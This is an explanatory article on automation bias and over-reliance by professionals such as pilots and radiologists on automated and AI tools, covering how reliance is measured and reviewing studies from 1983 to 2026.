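# Over-reliance by professionals on the outputs of AI tools and agents

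## What counts as over-reliance and how it is measured

Over-reliance on an automated tool means accepting its output when the output is wrong and the person using it could have judged better. It can occur wherever professionals work with software that offers its own judgement, such as a cockpit alarm, a mark on an X-ray or a draft diagnosis. Much of the research concerns automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated cue over seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The term comes from psychology but is now also used in law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it appears in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

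A French screening case shows how the mistakes can arise. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a commercial AI system first read mammograms and drew boxes around suspicious areas. A radiologist then read the same images with the boxes in view and could keep, delete or add boxes. In one woman, the AI system boxed a spot in the right breast that was not cancer and did not mark a cancer in the left breast, but the radiologist found it.

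The radiologist would have made a commission error, which means following an automated cue that is wrong, by recalling the woman for the harmless spot because it was boxed. Passing over the left breast because it had no box would have been an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. Both terms come from research on pilots and were later adopted in medicine. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2019 joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, states that radiologists are more prone to omission errors when they decide on many examinations in quick succession.

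### The terms

Two figures describe how often a diagnostic tool gives its user the chance to make either error. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls healthy. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, cite typical values for AI on chest X-rays of 0.87 and 0.89. Such a tool misses 13 of every 100 diseased patients and raises a false alarm for 11 of every 100 healthy ones. False alarms make up a larger share of its marks in screening, where few people are ill. Sossavi and colleagues put the prevalence of breast cancer in screening at 0.6%, or 6 women in 1,000. At that prevalence, a tool with the chest X-ray values would mark about 5 of the 6 diseased people and about 109 of the 994 healthy ones, so a reader would be right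 to reject most of its marks.

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting or discounting a tool's output when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect, but adds that the literature has not defined the idea well. Nobody can meet this standard in every case without already knowing which recommendations are wrong, so in practice researchers assess how well people tell good advice from bad.

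Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants, while automation bias means giving its output too much weight. A radiologist who stops inspecting the areas that the software left unmarked is complacent, even if the software has missed nothing. If a radiologist inspects an area the software has boxed, sees normal tissue and still reports a lesion because of the box, that is automation bias. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links complacency especially to highly reliable systems, whose users grow less vigilant, and automation bias to time pressure and heavy workload. The two overlap a good deal, and either can lead to an omission error.

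In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists, three of them residents, to look for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) with and without a commercial AI tool. Many trusted that the tool's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have overlooked. Radiologists in the study also said that having the tool's results at hand promotes complacency.

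How much checking is enough depends on verification cost, the time and effort needed to find out whether an output is right. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) says that an output is worth checking only if the expected loss the check prevents is greater than the verification cost. The rule was written for software that runs telephone networks, but it also applies to a radiologist. If a check catches every error, it saves on average a tenth of the loss from an error when the tool errs in one case out of ten, but only a hundredth when it errs in one out of a hundred. A professional who checks a better tool less often may therefore be acting sensibly, and less checking does not by itself prove complacency. There is also evidence that people are less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when the correction takes extra effort (*International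 AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Unlike a program that puts a single mark on an image, a tool-using agent gives the user many outputs to accept or reject. Such an agent is a language model that decides which programs to call, reads their results and continues until it gives an answer. Asked about a chest scan, it might call one program to outline a nodule and another to measure it, look up a guideline for nodules of that size, and then recommend a follow-up scan in six months. The outline, the diameter and the guideline are intermediate findings, which the agent obtains or states before it reaches its final answer, the recommendation. The trace is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasoning that a user can read. A doctor can over-rely on any of these separately, for instance by questioning the six months but accepting the diameter without checking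 it, and a wrong diameter can make the later steps wrong too.

### How experiments measure reliance

Sossavi and colleagues collected 1,760 double readings, with the AI system as first reader in about half and a radiologist in the rest. The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader also missed it in 32 of those. First readers raised 394 false alarms, and second readers accepted 201 of them. In 13 readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI system had correctly marked, which is under-reliance with a serious result.

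These figures alone don't show how many of the 32 and the 201 were over-reliance. Some of those cancers may have been so hard to see that the second radiologist would have missed them without a first reading, and some of the harmless spots may look suspicious to anyone. A person can agree with a tool, even a wrong one, because they reached the same judgement independently. To call the agreement over-reliance, we need to know, or at least estimate, what the person would have decided without the advice.

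One way to find out is to ask before showing the advice. The participant gives a first judgement, sees the tool's output and gives a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found this two-step design in 20 of them. It yields eight possible sequences, and researchers score them in different ways:

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Scored on the final decision alone | Scored on the first judgement too |
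|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | wrongly kept own view |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | rightly took the advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | wrongly took the advice |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | rightly kept own view |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
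| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The two methods differ on the top row, where a person was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong. The advice left this person no worse off, but scoring on the final decision alone counts the case as over-reliance. Ten of the 22 experiments scored that way. Ten others used the stricter method, which includes only the four rows where either the first judgement or the advice was correct, but not both. The remaining two used a third scheme that names all eight rows separately.

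Those four rows yield two ratios, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) write out as formulas in *Knowing About Knowing*. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice in which people corrected their judgement. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice in which people kept their judgement. One minus relative self-reliance is therefore the share of right first judgements that people abandoned after wrong advice, which is probably the most direct measure of over-reliance. The paper also defines an agreement fraction (how often the final decision matches the system's) and a switch fraction (how often people who disagreed at first adopted the system's answer). Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was right, so neither can distinguish over-reliance from appropriate reliance.

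Asking professionals for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice can reveal an error that the final report would hide. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) tested computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on a medical image for the reader. One physician in the study correctly identified a cancer, then withdrew the finding because the software had not marked it. Without a record of the first judgement, this would look like an ordinary miss. However, physicians who commit to an answer before seeing the advice may treat it differently from those who see the case and the advice together, as happens with many tools in daily use.

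Another way to measure over-reliance is to compare assisted readings with unaided ones, either from a separate group or from the same people at another time. Bernstein and colleagues tested the same people both ways and planted errors in the assistance. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen every result. Of these, 78 were correct, 8 were false alarms and 4 were misses.

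The radiologists' miss rate on the four cancers that the sham AI called normal was 2.7% when they worked alone. It rose to between 20.7% and 33.0% when they saw the wrong result, depending on how the researchers displayed it and whether they said they would keep it on file. On the eight healthy patients whom the AI called abnormal, the false alarm rate rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. Without the unaided session, someone might blame the AI for all the false alarms in the assisted sessions, when the same radiologists had raised them about half the time on their own. The experiment was small, with only five radiologists in the analysis, so the figures for missed cancers rest on 20 readings per session. Another limitation is that the unaided session always came first.

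Researchers plant errors because a good tool makes too few of its own to study, and because planting lets them choose which cases go wrong. Participants have to believe in the tool, so Bernstein and colleagues excluded the sixth radiologist, who had not fully believed the cover story. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A radiologist in a clinic might lose faith in software that failed so often, or stop checking software that almost never failed. The rate of planted errors can therefore raise or lower the over-reliance measured, and it is safest to use such experiments to learn how a wrong output affects a judgement, not how often this happens at work. Kim and colleagues avoided the deception by collecting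 scans on which a commercial product had made real false marks, but they also had to enrich the sample, so that ten of their twenty cases contained a false mark.

Even with a good baseline, deference to a wrong output may not be specific to automation, since people also defer to colleagues. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers faced errors from both AI and human first readers. With the correctness of the first reading held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI first reading as after a human one. Most of that difference came from false alarms. If anything, these radiologists were more sceptical of the software than of each other.

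A single score for appropriate reliance can also mislead, because when most advice is right, people can improve their score just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference easily explained by chance, and the explanations did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

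Questionnaires are easier to run than any of these designs, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included some. But stated trust in a tool is a poor guide to how people use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of r = 0.425 between stated reliance and actually following the advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between participants. Trust and behaviour can also differ for good reasons. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up on a positive AI finding because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. A trust questionnaire would record their doubt but not that they would still send the patient for a scan.

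In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers with no stake in the task. The ratios also apply only to questions with one right answer, where the advice is either right or wrong. A report drafted by a language model can contain both correct and incorrect statements, and Raees and Papangelis found that measures of reliance on such output were badly underexplored.

### When a fallible tool still helps

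Over-reliance does harm in particular cases, but a tool that causes some over-reliance can still be worth having. In an invented example, a professional is right in 80% of cases when working alone, 92% when the tool's advice is right, and 45% when the advice is wrong. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the professional's accuracy with it is 0.90 × 92% + 0.10 × 45% = 87.3%, which is 7.3 points better than working alone.

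To see how good the tool has to be, write *a* for the professional's accuracy alone, *g* for the gain from right advice, *h* for the loss from wrong advice and *p* for the tool's accuracy. Then:

assisted accuracy = *p*(*a* + *g*) + (1 − *p*)(*a* − *h*) = *a* + *pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*

This is greater than *a* when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*h*, that is, when

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

In the example, *g* is 12 points and *h* is 35, so the tool helps on average if its accuracy is above 35/47, or about 74.5%. This threshold depends on the user as much as on the tool, and it would fall to 50% if the professional learned to resist wrong advice and lost only 12 points to it.

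The gain and the loss can be converted into the ratios from the two-step experiments if we assume that the professional never abandons a right answer after right advice and never switches to one after wrong advice. The professional then corrects 12 of every 20 wrong first judgements when the advice is right, a relative AI reliance of 60%, and abandons 35 of every 80 right ones when the advice is wrong, about 44%. The same person therefore both under-relies and over-relies, and the average shows neither.

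The professional with the tool is 87.3% accurate, which is worse than the tool alone at 90%. With these numbers, the pair is more accurate than both the unaided professional and the tool alone only when the tool's accuracy is between 74.5% and about 84.9%. Above that range, the professional loses more correct answers by not following good advice than they gain by correcting the tool's mistakes.

Over 1,000 cases, the professional with the tool gets 873 right instead of 800. There are 108 more correct decisions in the 900 cases with right advice and 35 fewer in the 100 cases with wrong advice. Those 35 people are worse off because of the tool, but the average doesn't show this. It also counts all errors equally, though a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan do different amounts of harm.

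The calculation assumes that professionals working unaided would do equally well on the cases where the tool fails and on the rest, which may not hold in practice. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists working alone found nearly all the cancers that the sham AI was going to miss, so their accuracy on those cases could fall a long way. On the patients it was going to flag wrongly, they were right only about half the time even without it. The loss therefore has to be estimated from unaided readings of the same cases in which the tool errs. It is also likely to change as the tool improves, if highly reliable systems make their users less vigilant.

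AI assistance can also both improve and worsen the same people's work. With it, the three residents in the study by Kim and colleagues found all of the aneurysms, up from 69%. But on the spots that the software had wrongly marked, they answered "certainly not present" in 7 of 30 ratings, down from 19, and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans, up from 9.

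## Pilots and automated alerts, 1983–2010

Investigators attributed many aviation accidents to human error, and the industry and its regulators automated cockpits partly to reduce it, reasoning that people can no longer get a task wrong once a machine has taken it over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation may instead enlarge the problem. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck. Her short paper reports no new experiment, but it shaped much of the later research.

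Bainbridge pointed out that designers make errors too, and that these can cause many of a system's operating problems. Designers who try to eliminate the operator also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect rare events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators don't monitor equipment closely after it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

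Bainbridge also called it an impossible task for people to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. The computer may weigh more factors than the operator can, and faster, so the operator can't confirm in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should prevail when the two disagree.

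Taking over from automation is hard partly because skills fade without use, yet an operator usually has to step in when something unusual is happening and more skill than normal is needed. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to prepare this way. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. On a China Airlines flight in 1985, one engine lost power and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, so the crew did not see the problem. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply, suffering extensive damage.

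Bainbridge's remedies included automatic systems that fail obviously and regular practice at manual control. Where people must check a computer's decisions, she wanted the computer to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also cited a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

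*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to human factors, the discipline that studies people at work with machines. It argues that researchers in the field also tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, though few of their solutions would work without that variability.

### Misuse and disuse

By the 1990s there were examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms to cover the ways people deal with automation:

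- Use is switching automation on or off voluntarily.
- Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions.
- Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little.
- Abuse is automating a job without due regard for how this will affect the performance of the people who do it.

The last term, abuse, applies to designers and managers, and it covers Bainbridge's complaint that operators are left with a job that is a by-product of the automation. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may have begun with a designer's or manager's decision.

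"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) reports that false alarms commonly lead people to ignore or underuse automation. These false alarms often occur because designers don't consider how rare the danger is when they decide how sensitive to make an alarm. Engine fires, for example, are so rare that most warnings of them can be false, and a designer who tries never to miss a fire may produce a warning that pilots learn to ignore.

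### Experiments with pilots and students

Pilots sometimes act on false warnings, however. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors, including a false engine-fire alert. Every pilot who received the alert shut down the engine. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce an engine's power to idle on such an alert, not shut it down.

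The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This makes it risky to rely on people's accounts of their own checking. A crew that acted on an alert alone might sincerely report afterwards that other instruments had confirmed it.

This study had no unaided pilots for comparison, so it could not show how many of the omission errors the automation had caused. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick therefore compared 40 undergraduates who had an automated aid with 40 who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail.

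The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 such events over eight sessions, each lasting 8 minutes 20 seconds. The aid announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students should have ignored the aid in any conflict.

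The table below shows Skitka's averages. The unaided students received no prompts, and their score in the third row is calculated from their other scores.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 71.9 (82%) | 83.0 (94%) |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 (97%) | 3.6 (59%) |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | nearly all | 2.1 (35%) |
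| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The omission error rate was 41% with the aid and 3% without it. (In her discussion, Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, which does not match her average of 2.44 misses in six.) The commission error rate was 65%. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23% followed the aid all six times it was wrong.

Students with the automated aid did better overall than those without it, because the aid was right far more often than wrong. It raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on the other 12. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 80% of the time. It was right 88% of the time. A 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon put the break-even point lower, at about 70%. Aviation Today's *Safety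 in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the students' results as a warning about modern cockpit design and the growing use of automation.

The error rates probably do not carry over to real flights. The students took part for course credit, and pressing the wrong button harmed nobody. The aid also failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, which would be intolerable in an airliner. The scoring was also lenient on the six silent events, counting any response, even a wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed something. The experiment does establish that people with an aid can miss events that similar people without one usually catch.

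### Accountability, training and a second crew member

Mosier and colleagues also made some of their pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may mean that careful pilots feel more responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A general sense of being watched may therefore matter less than knowing that someone will examine one's decisions.

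Skitka tested whether a second crew member would act as a safeguard by giving the crew another chance to notice problems. The experiment used 144 students and a shorter version of the same task. Half of the 96 crews had one member and half had two. In the pairs, one student flew and operated the buttons while the other helped monitor the display and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

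The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. Crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. With only 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and a co-pilot with no arithmetic to do might have noticed more. Skitka also mentions a simulator study in which automation bias remained a problem for two-person crews of real pilots, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

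The same experiment tested three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, a second that they must verify them, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The groups averaged 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 commission errors. Only the third group made significantly fewer, and it still followed wrong instructions 43% of the time. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference. None of Skitka's interventions reduced omission errors.

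### Proposed mechanisms

One explanation is that pilots use automated cues as a shortcut. Without an alert, a pilot who suspects an engine fire has to check several instruments and combine their readings. An alert gives the pilot a conclusion first, and because it is usually right, accepting it saves effort and seems to carry little risk. The pilot may then stop checking too soon, give contrary evidence too little weight, or look straight at a contradictory reading without taking it in. These errors need different remedies, because a reminder to check does not help a pilot who has already checked and dismissed the result.

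People may also treat the machine as a colleague who shares the responsibility. Social loafing is the tendency to try less hard in a group. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched for brief flashes on a computer screen and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Students who used the aid in her own study made more errors if they felt that it let them offload responsibility, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, the students reported this feeling after the sessions, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

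A third explanation is that the errors come from how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks looks most often at those that need manual control and less at those a machine seems to be handling. They may do this without feeling that they have decided to trust the machine. But in the 1999 experiment, students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than those without it, nor did they find the work easier. If the aid had freed their attention for the joystick, their tracking should have improved, so attention alone does not easily explain the errors.

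Parasuraman and Manzey brought these explanations together in 2010, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention, and practice did not eliminate it.

Expertise did not prevent complacency either. In one of the studies reviewed, pilots with about 440 hours of flight experience detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In another, from 2005, experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation used a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they worked manually.

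The review also explains how complacency can grow. If a person skips a check and the automation is right, nothing bad happens, which encourages the person to skip the next one. A failure interrupts this cycle, and trust then recovers slowly. Reliability that varies over time keeps people more alert than constant reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, but Skitka found that it did reduce commission errors, though many remained.

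### The case for checking rarely

The psychologist Neville Moray argued in 2000, with Toshiyuki Inagaki, and again in 2003 that much of this research had not proved complacency. Because checking takes time and attention, it can be sensible to check a reliable system only rarely, and even someone who follows the best schedule will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the system fails. To prove complacency, researchers would have to work out the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often than that.

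The 1999 experiment supports the objection. Gauges returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, so a student would have had to look about 400 times over the eight sessions to be sure of catching every gauge event. Those looks could catch 78 events for a student without the aid, but an aided student needed them only for the four that the aid failed to announce. Students also had to attend to the joystick the whole time. It may have been quite reasonable for the aided students to look less often, even though they missed more events.

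Alberdi and colleagues (2009) made the related criticism that the word "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people miss problems a computer has not flagged, and that employers who accept this explanation may choose the wrong remedy. Training and new procedures are popular responses, but they do not address all the causes. Skitka's finding that training did not reduce omission errors fits this argument.

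Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that complacency has to be measured by how people check, not only by what they miss. They cited experiments by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) in which students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings the students needed to confirm each diagnosis and recorded which ones they opened. On average, the students opened too few to verify the diagnoses. This is better evidence of complacency than a missed failure, though Moray could still answer that a complete check is not always worth the effort.

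The aided students in the 1999 experiment also underestimated how reliable their aid was, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. By their own estimate, they had more reason to watch the gauges than the aid's true failure rate gave them. However, they made these estimates after the sessions and may have trusted the aid more while using it.

Moray's argument is a much weaker excuse for commission errors. With an alert, people know exactly when and where to look, so they don't have to keep watching. The students could have checked each instruction by glancing at a gauge or map they knew was accurate, on the same screen, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. The pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert had even less excuse, since they themselves said in interviews that the right response was to reduce the engine to idle.

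## Computer prompts in cancer screening and prescribing, 1998–2017

In June 1998, while psychologists were still running their experiments with pilots, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the ImageChecker M1000, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program for digitised mammograms. Its makers intended its prompts only to draw attention to areas that might be abnormal. The reader, the person who interprets the films, still had to decide whether those areas looked like cancer.

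Readers had to study the films in the usual way before looking at the marks. The MASAI trial of modern AI later kept this order, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). Used this way, CAD seemed to be a second reader that could do little harm. Suppose a reader finds 80% of cancers alone, the program marks half of those the reader misses, and the reader acts on half of these marks. Sensitivity rises to 80 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 85%. False marks might lead to unnecessary recalls for further tests, but the program could not make anyone miss a cancer. According to the device's official labelling, "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" when readers used it as directed.

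This reasoning depends on people searching just as carefully when they know that marks will follow. If the reader's own search found only 73% of cancers, the total would be 73 + 27 × 0.5 × 0.5, or just under 80%, and the benefit would be gone. Some early evaluations could not have detected such a loss, because they counted only how many overlooked cancers the program had marked and treated these as potential gains.

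*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reported an early test in which 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women whose screening result had been normal but who were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%. But they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%, and all 19 recalled more cases with CAD than without it.

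A larger British trial by Taylor and colleagues (2004) found no significant change. Its 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) read 180 cases twice, once with the ImageChecker and once without. The trial was designed to test whether less qualified readers with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. One could have concluded that readers ignored the marks.

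### Cancers without a mark

A computer reliability group at City University in London treated the reader and the program as two components of one system and wanted to know how often the reader failed when the program did. The British trial included only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, too few to answer this. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty had cancer, and the program had failed on 20 of those, either marking nothing or marking only harmless areas.

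Twenty readers from the trial went through the set with CAD. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, far below the 76% that readers had managed with CAD in the trial. The cancers might just have been very hard to see, so the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers without the marks:

| What CAD did | Cancers | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
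| Marked only other areas | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Left the films blank | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| All cancers | 30 | 68% | 52% |

The cases were hard, but their difficulty does not explain the difference. Experienced readers who knew where the cancers were judged six of them probably invisible on the films. After Alberdi and colleagues excluded these six, readers with CAD still recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, while readers without it recalled 54%.

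The researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random, which weakens the comparison. The readers with CAD also did nine percentage points worse on cancers that the program had marked correctly. That gap was not statistically significant, but it could mean that this group was more reluctant to recall anyone. If so, perhaps nine of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers were unrelated to the missing marks. Differences in qualifications probably don't explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

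Another reader study, reported by the medical news outlet Patient Care, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Of the cancers that CAD left unmarked, doctors identified 37.4% when they read alone and 30.1% when they used CAD. CAD made almost no difference on the cancers it marked (82.7% and 83.1%).

Experts who had been told to look at the film first may still have been misled by the absence of marks because they expected the program to catch what they missed and ended their search too early. Or they may have seen something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. They would then have been using CAD to classify what they had found, which its designers never intended. The original trial offers some support for this second explanation, since readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without CAD tended to move towards the correct decision, no recall,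 when they had it.

Readers had reason to be reassured by a film without marks. In the British trial, the program had marked most films, with or without cancer, so readers could infer little from a mark. Films without any marks, however, were roughly three times as common among healthy women as among women with cancer. Readers who had learned this were then given a test set in which nine cancers had no marks, and nobody warned them that the program would fail so often. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

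As in other experiments with an unusually high share of failures, the error rates do not carry over to clinics.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

The same group later returned to the British trial, which had the advantage that every reader had seen every case with and without CAD. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) suspected that CAD had helped some readers on some cancers and hindered others.

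The researchers defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill by *discriminating ability*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who recalls every woman with cancer and nobody else scores 1, and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then fitted two statistical models of the chance that a reader of given skill recalls a cancer of given difficulty, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without, and subtracted the second model's estimates from the first's.

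CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but lowered that of the six most discriminating readers on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, these six had recalled about 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers about 29%, so the loss was larger than their advantage.

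Pooling hides this because the groups are so unequal in size. The 44 readers and 45 easier cancers make 1,980 readings, so a gain of 1.6 points comes to about 32 more correct recalls. The six readers and 15 difficult cancers make only 90 readings, so a loss of 14.5 points comes to about 13 fewer. Together, these changes add about 19 correct recalls in a trial with 3,000 readings of cancers, a gain of 0.6 points that is easy to mistake for no effect. A trial with a larger share of highly skilled readers or difficult cancers could have found that CAD did harm.

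CAD also did worst on the cancers that readers most needed help with. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. It tended to miss the same cancers that people missed, and a second reader is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first reader's.

The finding about the six readers calls for caution, however, because Povyakalo and colleagues set the group boundaries after looking at the results and selected the six on the same unaided readings that served as the baseline. People who do unusually well on one occasion tend to do a little worse on the next, with or without a computer. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this effect was small because discriminating ability did not correlate significantly with sensitivity, but with so few readers that is weak evidence. They also found no significant effect when they grouped the cancers by whether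 CAD had marked them correctly, so the reanalysis does not show that wrong or missing marks caused the loss. The reanalysis is a good reason to report results separately for different readers and cases, but it is much weaker evidence that CAD harms the most skilled readers.

### CAD in routine screening

By the time of this reanalysis, CAD was widely used in the United States. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. At the seven facilities that began using CAD during the study, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. As FDAnews reported in *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Mammogram Interpretation 'Unclear'* (2007), the researchers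 could not clearly link the extra biopsies to better detection of invasive cancer.

Fenton measured overall accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that a reader rates a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without. It was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite these figures as evidence that CAD degraded accuracy across a whole population. The pattern is consistent with readers following false marks, but only seven facilities supplied the readings with CAD, and their staff were still getting used to it.

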